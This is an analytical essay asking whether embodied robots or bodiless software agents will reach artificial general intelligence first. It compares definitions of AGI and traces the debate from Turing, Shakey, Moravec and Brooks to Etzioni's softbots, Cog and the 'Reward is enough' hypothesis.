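# Robots or Software Agents: Which Will Reach Artificial General Intelligence First, and Does the Physical World Demand It?

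## The question, its parts and the definitions of AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for a machine about as capable as people across a wide range of tasks, unlike a program that can only play chess or sort X-ray images. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud. Shane Legg independently came up with the same phrase in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel.

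The term's two origins already differed on physical work. Gubrud, writing about military technology, wanted a machine usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind, which covers work on factory floors and battlefields. Legg and Goertzel meant a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do. In *Position*, the Google DeepMind paper better known as *Levels of AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) note that this wording leaves physical tasks aside.

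People who work on AI have argued since the 1940s about what form the first machine with general intelligence will take. Some expect software that works through computers and, later, the internet. Others expect a robot, or something like a self-driving car, often because they think acting in the physical world requires general intelligence. The argument includes several separate disagreements, and a person can favor robots on one and software on another.

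### The machines and how they learn

A software agent is an AI system that has no body and acts through code, a screen, a keyboard or a network. To file an expense claim, for example, it opens the form, reads the receipts, types in the figures and submits it. The AI model runs inside a harness, which is ordinary software that gives the model tools and memory and carries its commands to the computer.

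An embodied system senses and acts through a physical body. To load a dishwasher, it has to find the plates under the cutlery, grip a wet one without dropping it, notice that the lower rack is full and move a pan. Engineers call a kitchen like this unstructured because nobody has arranged it to suit the machine. On a car assembly line, by contrast, each part arrives at the same spot and angle.

Robots and software agents both need a policy, the rule that turns what the system observes into its next action. The policy is usually a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose adjustable numbers (parameters) are set during training. In standard notation, π(a | o) is the probability of taking action a after observing o. For a software agent, o might be a screenshot and a might be a keystroke. For a robot, o is a set of camera images and joint angles, and a is a set of motor commands,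 which the policy must issue many times a second.

Reinforcement learning is one way to get a good policy. The system tries something and receives a number called the reward, such as 1 if the expense claim went through and 0 if it did not. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters to make the actions that led to reward more likely. This cycle repeats, often millions of times, in search of the policy with the highest expected total reward. Software agents can make their attempts in thousands of copies at once, while a physical robot has to make them in real time and can break objects in the process.

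In pretraining, developers train a model on a very large body of existing data, for instance by having it predict the next word across much of the text on the internet, before adapting it to particular tasks. This reduces the need for trial and error. A world model is an internal model that predicts how an environment will change, including in response to actions. It gives the probability of the next observation given the present one and the action taken. A robot with a good world model can predict, without trying it, that pulling a plate from the bottom of a stack will bring the stack down.

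### Necessity, pressure and order

The necessity claim is that general intelligence cannot arise without a body. A bodiless machine with general intelligence would refute it. The claim is easy to confuse with a decision to include physical skill in the definition of "AGI", which no experiment could refute. Wang and Sun (2025) mention both in *Toward Embodied AGI*, a review of robot learning, where they say it is widely recognised that embodied AI is either an essential pathway to AGI or part of its definition. This view is less widely accepted than they suggest. Morris and colleagues say there is "some debate" about the matter. They allow that a body may prove necessary for the world knowledge behind some cognitive tasks, or may be one path among others, but they do not require one for AGI.

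According to the pressure argument, a machine needs general intelligence to cope with the unstructured physical world, so work on such machines will produce general intelligence. This conclusion does not follow, because the premise is about what the task requires, while the conclusion is a forecast about what research will produce. For example, an interpreter working in Japanese at a summit must be fluent, but few people learn the language by interpreting at summits.

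The order question is whether robots or software agents will reach AGI first. The answer depends on factors that the other two claims don't cover, such as how funding is divided, how much training data exists and how much a failed attempt costs.

Suppose the conditional in the pressure argument is true, and no machine can cope with an unstructured kitchen, building site or hospital ward without general intelligence. Then a fully capable household robot cannot arrive before general intelligence does. This does not rule out a software agent reaching general intelligence years earlier through text and code. Someone who accepts the conditional can therefore consistently expect software first, and has some reason to, because the robot also needs good hands, a sense of touch and reliable motors. The pressure argument supports robots first only if there is no easier route to general intelligence.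 That assumption is close to the necessity claim and needs its own evidence.

If the necessity claim is true and general intelligence cannot arise without a body, software agents cannot reach it first. If the claim is false, the order remains open, since robots might still be first if most of the effort goes into them. Much also depends on how strictly one interprets "without a body". A model pretrained on human writing has no physical experience of its own, but the people who wrote the text did, and a defender of the necessity claim must decide whether that indirect experience counts.

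One can also accept the necessity claim and reject the pressure argument. Someone might think that minds like ours need bodies to develop, but that a large enough collection of narrow skills will one day clean houses without general intelligence.

### Three definitions of AGI

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, as The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) reported at the time. The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This wording does not exclude physical work, and bricklaying and nursing are economically valuable. Morris and colleagues conclude in a footnote that OpenAI probably did not intend the Charter to imply robotics, because the company closed its robotics division in 2021. The closure is thin evidence, since it came three years after the text and a company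 can drop a line of research for reasons unrelated to how it defines its goal.

OpenAI has also defined AGI more loosely. Its *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses the phrase "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", without mentioning work. More recently, the company has put less emphasis on AGI. *OpenAI redefines its mission* (heise online, 2026) describes new principles from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that focus more on the present than the Charter did.

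*Levels of AGI* took the opposite view on physical work. After comparing nine earlier definitions, Morris and colleagues set out six principles. One is to count cognitive tasks and metacognitive ones, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help, but not physical tasks. They hold that physical ability makes a system more general but is not a prerequisite for AGI. They observe that most definitions already concentrate on cognitive tasks and that physical capabilities lagged behind the others. That lag reflected the state of engineering in 2023, and it seems a weak basis for a definition.

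Their scale grades a system by how it compares with skilled adults on most non-physical tasks. "Competent AGI" performs at least at the 50th percentile, "Expert" at the 90th and "Exceptional" at the 99th, while a superhuman system outperforms everyone. "Emerging AGI", the level below Competent, is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. They placed ChatGPT and its rivals at this level in September 2023, though Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig were already calling such models AGI.

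*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed of the three definitions. It requires an AGI to have at least the range of mental abilities of a well-educated adult, and to be at least as good at each. The paper measures this with the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from a century of test results. Each of ten domains, among them reasoning, working memory and visual processing, counts for 10 percent of the score, and a total of 100 percent means AGI. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 percent. GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57 percent, including zero for storing new long-term memories.

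Hendrycks and colleagues exclude motor skills and touch from the score because they want to measure the mind "rather than the quality of its actuators or sensors". A standard version of the theory they borrowed is broader, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists its sixteen broad abilities, including tactile, kinesthetic and psychomotor ones that the AGI definition drops. The speed domain still tests the only sort of physical skill a software agent needs, since one task is to draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds.

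Hendrycks and colleagues use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for a machine that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. But one of those colleagues, the psychologist Gary Marcus, had included physical work in his tests for AGI three years earlier. One of the five tests he proposed in 2022 was to work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen.

### A system that cannot load a dishwasher

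Is a system AGI if it is better than people at every job that can be done remotely, but cannot load a dishwasher?

By the definition of Hendrycks and colleagues, a system that can do remote jobs but can't load a dishwasher is very probably an AGI, and the dishwasher is irrelevant. Some doubt remains because they test abilities rather than jobs. They warn of "capability contortions", in which a system uses one strength to cover for a missing ability, for example by rereading an enormous transcript because it cannot form lasting memories. A system that did all its jobs this way could score below 100 percent. But they also expect that workaround to fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context, and many remote jobs need that much.

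On Morris and colleagues' scale, the system is at least a Competent AGI, and probably a good deal higher, but only because they exclude physical tasks. They write that to show something is not an AGI at a given level, one need only find tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. Most adults can load a dishwasher, so the system would fail if physical tasks counted.

Google DeepMind's later framework makes the case harder to decide. Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties and compare a system's score on each with the scores of a sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Under one faculty, the generation of outputs, they list both computer control and motor control, meaning control of "a body or robotic actuators". Our system would do badly on motor control and very well on text, speech and mouse movements. Whether it still beats the median person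 on the whole faculty depends on how the scores are combined, which Burnell and colleagues don't specify.

The Charter's definition depends on the word "most", which can be tested against data on jobs. Early in the pandemic, Dingel and Neiman (2020), in *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, worked out what share of American jobs people could do entirely from home. They used surveys of workers in almost 1,000 occupations and ruled out any occupation that met at least one of fifteen conditions, such as that handling objects was very important to it or that most respondents worked outdoors every day. Using 2018 employment figures, they found that 37 percent of jobs could be done from home. These jobs accounted for 46 percent of wages because they pay better than average.

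So the system falls clearly short of "most" by jobs and narrowly short by wages. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, used GPT-4o to classify individual tasks instead of whole jobs and found that about 34 percent of tasks could be done remotely.

Dingel and Neiman consider 37 percent an upper bound on the share of jobs that people can do from home. It includes 98 percent of teachers, for example, and reclassifying them would lower the figure by about six percentage points. But the figure may be too low for what a software agent could do, because some of the conditions that rule out an occupation have little to do with manual work. An occupation fails if working directly with the public is very important to it, or if its workers hardly use email. Occupations that failed on only one condition held 14 percent of employment, and dealing with the public was the most common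 of these conditions. Even if a software agent could do all of those jobs, the total would reach only 51 percent.

Whether the system would pass also depends on the place. It would pass in San Jose, in Silicon Valley, where remote jobs made up 51 percent of employment and 66 percent of wages. In Las Vegas the figures were 30 and 37 percent, and in Mexico and Turkey fewer than a quarter of jobs qualified as remote. The Charter does not specify whose economy it means, or whether to count jobs, tasks or pay. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026), a comparison of rival definitions, makes the related criticism that economic definitions cannot be used to judge existing systems until there is evidence that those systems have actually taken over human labour. The thought experiment assumes the system has that ability, but the meaning of "most" is still open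 to dispute.

Measured by American wages, the system needs only a little over 4 percent more to pass the halfway mark. It could get there by taking on one or two large physical occupations, such as driving, without learning to do kitchen work. The Charter therefore counts physical work but does not require general physical competence. Wang and Sun's definition of "Embodied AGI" does, since the system must perform diverse, open-ended real-world tasks at a human level. A machine that cannot handle a dishwasher is far from meeting that standard.

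Forecasts also differ on whether AGI includes physical work. The forecasting site Metaculus runs two AGI questions, and only one includes a robotics task. If AGI must be able to do physical work in general, a software agent without a body cannot reach it first, however capable it is, and the remaining question is how long capable robots will take to follow capable software. If AGI does not require physical work, either robots or software agents could reach it first, and which one will is an empirical question.

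## 1948 to 1993: robots first or software first

The British mathematician Alan Turing considered both routes in "Intelligent Machinery", a report he wrote for Britain's National Physical Laboratory in 1948. He suggested that one way to build a thinking machine would be to replace every part of a man with machinery, using television cameras, microphones, loudspeakers, wheels, mechanical hands and an electronic brain. The machine would have to roam the countryside to find things out for itself, and Turing thought it would be a serious danger to ordinary citizens. Even then it would have no contact with food, sex or sport. He thought this was probably the "sure" way to produce a thinking machine, but much too slow and impractical.

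He proposed starting instead with a brain that had little or no body, and listed five fields it could work in: games such as chess and poker, learning languages, translation, cryptography and mathematics. He favored games and cryptography because they need little contact with the outside world. Learning a language would be the most impressive of the five because it is the most human, but he thought it depended too heavily on sense organs and movement to be feasible.

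In 1948 Turing favored software for practical reasons, but two years later he was less decided. In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", Turing (1950) proposed the imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in a typed conversation, and ended with advice on where to begin. He wrote that many people would start with a very abstract activity such as chess. He also suggested giving the machine "the best sense organs that money can buy" and teaching it English as adults teach a child, by pointing at things and naming them. He did not know which approach was right and thought researchers should try both.

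Earlier in the same paper he had argued that a learning machine could manage without legs, and possibly without eyes. He thought the case of Helen Keller, the American writer who lost her sight and hearing in infancy, showed that education can take place as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions somehow. But Keller still needed her body to learn her first words, which her teacher spelled into one of her hands, famously while water from a pump ran over the other.

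Turing also leaned toward the low end of estimates of the brain's storage capacity, which ran from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits. He believed that the higher types of thinking used only a very small fraction of it, and that visual impressions probably took up most of the rest. He would have been surprised if a machine needed more than 10⁹ digits to play the imitation game well, at any rate against a blind man. If he was right, reasoning and conversation need much less storage than sight does.

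### Why the first robots were slow

Between 1966 and 1972, engineers at the Stanford Research Institute built and improved Shakey, the first mobile robot that could plan its own actions. It was a wobbly cabinet on wheels with a television camera, a range finder and bump sensors, and it worked in a few rooms that held large, plainly painted blocks. A person could type an instruction to push a block off a platform. Shakey could not climb, so its software generated a plan to find a ramp, push it against the platform, roll up it and push the block off.

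Shakey's software first turned camera images into a model of the rooms, made up of logical statements such as "the robot is in room A". A planning program called STRIPS then searched for a series of actions that would make the goal statement true. STRIPS described each action by the statements that must be true beforehand and those the action adds and removes. For example, going from room A to room B requires the robot to be in room A and next to the door. The action removes "the robot is in room A" and adds "the robot is in room B". Shakey then carried out the plan, taking new pictures along the way to correct its estimate of its position.

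Seeing and planning both required a lot of computation by the standards of the time. Picking out a block in one picture required arithmetic on thousands of points. The number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length, so with ten possible actions at each step, there are ten billion ten-step plans. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), noted in *Intelligence without Reason* (1991) that Shakey and its best-known successors all used computers that were not on the robot. This let them use the most powerful machines available, but they still worked only in mostly static surroundings. In some of Shakey's experiments a person secretly moved a block, but usually only once in a run of many hours.

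The Stanford Cart was a camera on a wheeled platform that Hans Moravec programmed in the 1970s. At each stop, the camera slid along a rail and took nine pictures, from which the program estimated the distance to nearby objects. The Cart then rolled forward one meter and repeated the process. Each meter took 10 to 15 minutes, and a 20-meter indoor course with a few obstacles took about five hours.

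### Moravec's paradox and the computing power of the brain

In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec wrote that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, and difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This observation is now known as Moravec's paradox. That year, the chess computer Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen in a tournament game, though no robot of the time could have put away the pieces in an ordinary living room.

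He attributed this to evolution. The large sensory and motor regions of the human brain are the result of about a billion years of natural selection, because animals that misjudged a jump or overlooked a predator left fewer descendants. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, so selection has had little time to improve it. As a result, people see and walk superbly and without apparent effort, but are rather bad at long division. A mediocre machine can therefore match us at long division, while a machine has to be extremely good to match us at seeing and walking.

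Moravec also estimated how much computing power a machine would need to match the whole brain. He began with the retina, the sheet of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because biologists knew roughly what it computes and roboticists had written programs that did similar work.

1. About one million nerve fibers run from the retina to the brain, and each signals whether there is an edge or some movement in a small patch of the image.
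2. A robot vision program needs about 100 computer instructions to detect an edge or a movement at one point.
3. The retina updates its signals about ten times a second. Matching it therefore takes 1,000,000 × 100 × 10, or one billion, instructions per second.
4. The brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina but about 100,000 times its volume. Moravec chose a factor between the two, 10,000, which gave ten trillion instructions per second for the whole brain.

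The first three steps explain much of the paradox. The computers in AI laboratories of the 1970s ran at about a million instructions per second, a thousandth of Moravec's estimate for the retina alone. That was fast enough for a program that solved algebra problems, but a program that had to see could do so only very slowly, as the Cart did.

The fourth step is much weaker because it assumes that somebody could write programs about as efficient as an edge detector to do the work of the rest of the brain, and nobody knew how to write most of them. The estimate also depends on the scaling factor. Scaling by volume, as Moravec did in later work, gives 100 trillion instructions per second, ten times the figure in the book. Moravec wrote in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, an essay on the site Writings by Ray Kurzweil, that personal computers in 1999 matched the nervous systems of insects and would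 have to be a million times more powerful to do the job of a human brain. He expected two or three more decades of progress to close the gap. A millionfold increase takes about 20 doublings, so he was simply extrapolating from the 1990s, when computing power for a given price doubled roughly every year.

In *Mind Children*, Moravec also predicted that a $10 million supercomputer would achieve humanlike performance before 2010. In 2002 a Japanese supercomputer, the Earth Simulator, passed ten trillion calculations per second, the speed he had estimated was necessary. It cost far more than $10 million, and nobody could make it behave like a person. The failure was probably partly because his hardware estimate was too low and partly because the right software didn't exist.

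Moravec favored the robot route. In an essay for the website Edge, he described programs he was developing for industrial machines. The programs needed about a billion calculations per second, which he compared to the brainpower of a guppy. Next would come home robots, starting with a vacuum cleaner that maps a house and empties its own dustbag. Larger "universal" robots with ten times the computing power would do simple chores, as inflexibly as a lizard. He expected customers to pay for each stage, and thought the evolution of our ancestors would be a rough guide to later stages.

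But the paradox suggests that software will come first. If abstract work is easy for machines and physical work is hard, software should match people at office work before robots match them at housework. The paradox doesn't show that either kind of machine will have general intelligence, and chess programs and robot vacuum cleaners are both narrow. Still, it is an odd thing to cite in an argument for robots, as *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment* (Tan and Jaiswal, 2023) does. The paper restates it as the adage that what is hard for humans is easy for AI and the reverse, and adds that GPT-4 had passed the bar exam, which many people can't, while billions of people get around and find food every day.

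They conclude that everyday physical life is the truer test of AGI, and that most discerning researchers would not be convinced by a system that had never operated a robot for a long time in uncontrolled surroundings. They may be right about what would convince researchers, but that doesn't settle whether robots or software agents will reach AGI first.

### Control without a central model

Brooks thought Shakey's problems came from its design and that a faster computer would not fix them. In "Intelligence without Representation", written in 1987 and published in 1991, he compared AI researchers to engineers of the 1890s who take a short ride on a Boeing 747, then go home and copy the seats and windows without having seen what keeps the aircraft in the air. He thought AI researchers had similarly copied the visible parts of human thought, such as logical argument, and left out the perception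 and movement that underlie it. Jordanous (2020), in a retrospective also titled *Intelligence without Representation*, calls the paper a seminal work in the history of AI.

Shakey's designers had divided the job into stages of seeing, building a model, planning and acting, none of which does anything useful without the others. Brooks instead divided the job into behaviors, each of which connects sensors to motors and works on its own. He called this the subsumption architecture, and *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) describes how it worked in a series of robots at MIT.

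The first of these robots, Allen, had three layers. The bottom layer avoided obstacles. It treated each sonar echo as a push away from the object that caused it, with a strength proportional to the inverse square of the distance. If the combined push was strong enough, Allen moved in that direction. A separate reflex stopped Allen if something was right in front of it. With only this layer, Allen sat in the middle of a room until someone approached, then scurried away. The second layer added a push in a random direction, chosen about every ten seconds, which made Allen wander without hitting things. The third layer picked distant places and steered toward them.

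A higher layer took control by suppression, which briefly blocked a lower layer's message and replaced it with the higher layer's own. On most of the robots the block lasted less than a tenth of a second, so the higher layer had to keep sending messages to stay in control. If it stopped working, the lower layers carried on.

A more ambitious robot, Herbert, wandered around offices and took empty soda cans from people's desks. It had 15 behaviors for its arm alone, and none of the robot's behaviors sent messages to any other. The behavior that found cans drove Herbert until its arm was lined up with one. The arm began to reach when its own behaviors detected that the wheels had stopped turning. The hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between its fingers, so Herbert could also take a can that a person handed to it. Brooks gave no figures for how often the whole sequence succeeded.

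Brooks summed up the principle as "the world is its own best model". A sensor reading shows how things are now, whereas a stored map can be out of date or incomplete. From this he developed the physical grounding hypothesis, which holds that an intelligent system's representations must be grounded in the physical world. The hypothesis is related to the philosophical problem of how symbols get their meaning. It requires a machine to get all its knowledge through physical sensors and express all its goals as physical action. Brooks ruled out typed input and output because they are not physically grounded, and a software agent has little else. His hypothesis is therefore a version of the necessity claim, although he presented it as a bet that evidence could overturn.

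He acknowledged that there was little evidence. He wrote that neither his approach nor the older one seemed close to human-level intelligence, and that both relied on "vague hopes" about generalizing. Older AI showed sophisticated reasoning in simplified settings, while his robots did simple things in messy ones. He did not yet know how to make more than about a dozen behaviors work together, or how to build new ones automatically. His team designed each layer by hand. In a footnote, he described the approach as completely unrelated to neural networks.

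### Does evolutionary time measure difficulty?

Brooks also argued from the history of life. By his timetable, single cells appeared 3.5 billion years ago, the first fish and other vertebrates about 550 million years ago, and humans in roughly their present form 2.5 million years ago. Agriculture and writing came only in the last few thousand years. Some of his dates are wrong, including 19,000 years ago for agriculture, but his argument doesn't depend on them. Moving and sensing had taken most of evolutionary history to develop, so he reasoned that they must be the harder part. He inferred that language, reason and expert knowledge are "all rather simple" once a creature can move around in a changing environment and sense enough of it to survive and reproduce.

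One problem is that, on Brooks's own dates, 84 percent of the history of life had passed before the first vertebrate appeared. For much of that period, evolution was producing cells, photosynthesis and the chemistry of metabolism, which a robot builder replaces with a battery and motors. The time before humans is about 1,400 times as long as the time since if we count from single cells, but about 220 times as long if we count from the first vertebrates. The ratio is still large, but it depends heavily on the starting point.

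Evolution also doesn't work toward a goal, as engineers do. A trait can appear late because it is hard to produce, because it needs other traits first, or because it didn't help survival until then. Turing had already pointed out that an experimenter can be quicker than natural selection, since an experimenter isn't restricted to random mutations and can look for a change that fixes a known weakness. Aircraft designers, for example, didn't need millions of years to achieve flight once they had light engines.

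How many times a trait has evolved may be a better sign of its difficulty than when it first appeared. Eyes evolved independently dozens of times, and powered flight evolved four times, in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats. Human language evolved once, as far as anyone knows. By this measure, language looks like the hard part, the opposite of Brooks's conclusion.

In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man* (1991), the cognitive scientist David Kirsh offers another explanation for the late burst of progress. He points out that people with language can store precise information and teach it to their children, and that culture spreads information much faster than genes do. This would explain why the higher mental skills developed so quickly even if they are not simple. It fits the most recent part of Brooks's timetable especially well, since writing and expert knowledge spread through teaching and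 needed no new genes.

Brooks considered another reading of his timetable, that symbols might be the key invention and AI researchers could skip the early stages and start with them. He rejected it because robots that relied on symbols performed worse than physically grounded ones. That comparison was fair for robots that have to get around an office. But it provides little evidence about whether a machine without a body could do mathematics or write a contract, because the grounded robots had no results in those areas.

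Moravec's version of the evolutionary argument is stronger because it assumes less. He needed to assume only that long selection has made animals very good at moving and perceiving, so that a machine has a lot to match, and not that time measures difficulty in general. Even so, the best evidence for his paradox comes from engineering. Robohub's *from disembodied bytes to robots that think and act like humans* describes how roboticists learned that a few years of hardware and software work would not reproduce what evolution had taken so long to accomplish. They learned this by building robots, so the evidence doesn't depend on how old vertebrates are.

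### What a household robot needs

Kirsh argued mainly against a different claim, which he attributed to Brooks, that 97 percent of human activity needs no concepts. A person who has a concept, in Kirsh's sense, can pick out what many situations have in common and combine it with other ideas. Someone with the concept "red" knows that apples and paint can both be red, and can imagine a blue object as red.

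He accepted that a machine could do a surprising amount without concepts. A jigsaw puzzle can be solved largely by eye, because the shape of a gap shows which piece fits, and a correct piece never makes a later one harder to place. In a building with identical doors, a robot can find a door by looking for two corners in the right positions and ignoring its other features. In such cases the surroundings contain enough information to determine the next action.

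Kirsh then listed five kinds of activity in which they don't. A person may have to predict what other people will do, or prepare for something out of sight. Following a recipe or taking advice requires understanding a situation from a point of view other than one's own. Some tasks require problem solving, such as making room in a refrigerator for a new pot. Creative activities, including much of our use of language, are not responses to anything in view. Making tea for guests involves several of these. Pouring and stirring need only reflexes, but someone must work out how many cups to put out and how to stack them on the tray so they don't fall on the way to the parlor.

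Kirsh's test case was a household robot that makes a midnight snack. If it were built on Brooks's plan, it would open the refrigerator and let the contents and its strongest current need decide what to take. Kirsh thought this would fail as soon as the robot had to balance taste, diet, appearance and a good lunch the next day. It would also have trouble with new objects. If its grasping behavior depended on the red streak and shiny circular top of a soda can, it wouldn't work on a coffee cup, and there would always be another object that needed a new layer.

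All this counts against the idea that a designer can reach human-level ability by adding more and more reflexes, but it does not show that a body is unnecessary. It gives some support to the pressure argument's premise, since Kirsh argued that a robot in an ordinary home needs memory, foresight, concepts and an understanding of other people. He and Brooks disagreed about what such a robot should have inside it, but neither thought household work was easy.

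### Software as a real environment

Oren Etzioni (1993), a computer scientist at the University of Washington, shared Brooks's aim of studying complete agents in real environments instead of isolated programs in toy worlds. But in *Intelligence without Robots*, he argued that robotics was "neither necessary nor sufficient" for this, because operating systems and databases are real environments too. They aren't designed to make AI experiments easier, and an agent in one has incomplete information and works while other users change files.

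He gave two reasons to prefer software. First, software agents take less money, effort and expertise to build, and researchers can experiment on them systematically. Second, researchers can avoid "thorny but peripheral" problems of perception and movement and work on planning and reasoning. The first reason holds whether or not Brooks was right, but the second assumes the point in dispute, since Brooks thought that perception and movement were the core of intelligence and that planning was peripheral.

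Etzioni's group built a working example called a softbot, short for software robot, which accepted a goal and worked out which commands to give a computer running the Unix operating system. Etzioni and Weld (1994), in *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet*, described a later version for the internet. Its "effectors" were programs such as ftp, which transfers files, and email, and its "sensors" were early search services such as archie and gopher. The parallel with a robot was deliberate, and the softbot was a forerunner of the software agents that now work through browsers and command lines.

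University of Washington Magazine's *UW computer scientists work to make computers smarter* described a demonstration of a softbot named Rodney, which tracked down a person's phone number through a chain of online sources. Etzioni then asked whether it knew anyone in Maryland, and it answered with the person it had just looked up. He said a computer hacker could have done the search a little faster, but the point was not having to do it. The task was narrow and suited the machine, and a single demonstration shows little about reliability. Still, a university group had an agent that worked in a real environment at close to the speed of a skilled person, without motors, batteries or cameras.

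### Cog

In 1993 Brooks moved from insect-like robots to a humanoid. He and Lynn Andrea Stein set out the plan in "Building Brains for Bodies". Their robot would learn to think by building on its bodily experience and taking on increasingly abstract tasks, somewhat as an infant does. The robot, Cog, had a head with cameras for eyes, a torso and two arms, but no legs.

Over the following decade the MIT team gave Cog many separate skills. It could flick its eyes to a new object and keep its gaze steady while its head moved. It learned to point at things it saw by trying, checking where its hand ended up and correcting the error. Its arms could turn a crank, work a saw and keep a Slinky moving, using simple oscillators that adjusted to the feel of the load. It could also find faces. In later experiments it poked objects to see which parts of the scene moved together, which helped it tell an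 object from the table underneath.

Cog never progressed to abstract thought. It did not learn to hold a conversation or plan a task of several steps, and its skills did not build on each other as the plan had required. Researchers designed most of these skills one at a time, so when the project ended in the early 2000s, they still had not solved the problem Brooks had listed in 1990 of how to combine many behaviors into one competent system.

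Cog's failure is evidence that a humanlike body and careful engineering aren't enough for general intelligence. It isn't strong evidence against the claim that a body is necessary, because a machine that needs a body may still fail for lack of something else. Cog had crude hands, little sense of touch and very little experience compared with a child. Brooks has continued to stress the importance of touch, most recently in a skeptical 2025 essay on humanoid robots.

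## Why the physical world might demand general intelligence

Kirsh's examples of making tea and a midnight snack suggest that household work takes more than reflexes. The pressure argument goes further, and adds a premise about customers:

1. The physical world keeps producing situations that a robot has not met before.
2. A robot can handle all of them reliably only if it has general competence.
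3. Customers will pay only for reliable robots.
4. Therefore, robotics will produce general competence.

Even if the three premises are true, the conclusion follows only if engineers can build what customers want and can't satisfy them in some easier way.

### AI-complete problems

Computer scientists call a task AI-complete if only a machine with human-level intelligence could do it. Most accounts credit Fanya Montalvo with coining the term in the 1980s, by analogy with "NP-complete" in the theory of computation. NP is a class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, such as filling in a very large sudoku grid. An NP problem is NP-complete if a computer can quickly translate every other NP problem into it, so a fast method for solving any NP-complete problem would give a fast method for all of NP.

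Mathematicians have proved that thousands of problems are NP-complete, but nobody has a comparable proof for the everyday tasks that people call AI-complete, so that label is mostly a hunch. The Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, gave human-level vision and human-level understanding of language as its two examples, and the second doesn't require a body.

The claim that housework requires general intelligence could be wrong for the same reason a similar guess about chess was. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but it could do nothing except play chess. Hofstadter had wrongly assumed that a machine would have to play chess the way people do.

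### Complex surroundings and the function of minds

The premise that new situations require general competence has a counterpart in biology. In *Complexity and the Function of Mind in Nature* (1996), the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith examined the environmental complexity thesis, which holds that the function of cognition is to help an agent deal with complexity in its environment. He used "complexity" to mean variety, so an environment is complex if it can be in many different states.

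Godfrey-Smith used simple models to show that flexible behavior is better than a fixed habit only under certain conditions. For example, an animal that always hides from predators loses feeding time, but one that never hides is likely to be eaten. Hiding only when it smells a predator is the best policy if the smell is reliable enough to justify the effort of detecting it. If the smell is unreliable, the animal may do better by always hiding or never hiding.

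The thesis explains what cognition is for, but it does not predict that a complex environment will produce cognition, because there are other ways to cope. Octopuses and oysters are both mollusks and live in the same seas, but an oyster deals with most dangers by closing its shell. A robot vacuum cleaner copes more like the oyster. It moves slowly and has a bumper, so it can run into an unfamiliar object without needing to identify it.

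*NeuroAI and Beyond*, a workshop report by Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026), goes further than Godfrey-Smith. It describes intelligence as adaptive behavior that lets an organism learn, survive and reproduce in a complex, changing environment. It hypothesizes that embodiment is necessary for general intelligence, though perhaps not sufficient, partly because the only agreed examples of intelligent agents have bodies. But those agents are also all made of living cells, and the argument gives no reason to treat the body, rather than the cells, as essential. The report's definition of an embodied system also includes simulated ones, so a program that never leaves a data center could meet the requirement.

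### The coffee test

Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak once told an interviewer that he doubted a robot would ever be able to walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. By 2012, Ben Goertzel and other AGI researchers had turned this remark into a test. To pass, a robot has to enter an ordinary American home, find the coffee machine, work out what its buttons do, find the coffee and a mug, and brew a cup.

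The coffee test can reveal whether a machine depends on a familiar layout, but it is a weaker measure of general intelligence because the goal never changes. Most coffee machines come in a few types and sit on a kitchen counter, so a developer could train a robot for this one task. Marcus's requirement that a machine cook competently in an arbitrary kitchen is harder to prepare for.

A robot could also fail the coffee test because of its hands. To check for this, a person could operate the same robot by remote control. If the person can't make coffee with it either, the robot's failure isn't evidence that it lacks intelligence.

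### The kitchen robot in "Reward is enough"

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known recent statement of the idea that a rich environment produces intelligence. It hypothesizes that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximize reward. If so, an agent that learned to maximize a simple reward in a complex enough environment would acquire those abilities without separate training for each.

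"Reward Is Enough" gives the example of a kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness. To maximize that reward, the robot would presumably need perception to tell clean utensils from dirty ones, even when they are damaged, half hidden, encrusted with food or obscured by glare. It would also need memory to recall where the utensils are, motor control to handle them, language to predict future mess from conversation, and social intelligence to encourage young children to make less of it.

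"Reward is enough" gives a similar list of abilities for a squirrel, whose reward is to avoid hunger. The squirrel needs to recognize good nuts, plan where to bury them, remember the places and bluff so that others don't steal them. This example weakens the argument that the physical world demands general intelligence. A squirrel copes with weather, injury and unfamiliar terrain in a physical world that nobody has simplified for it, without anything like human intelligence. The kitchen robot's task is harder mostly because of the people in the kitchen, who talk, change their minds and have preferences about where things go.

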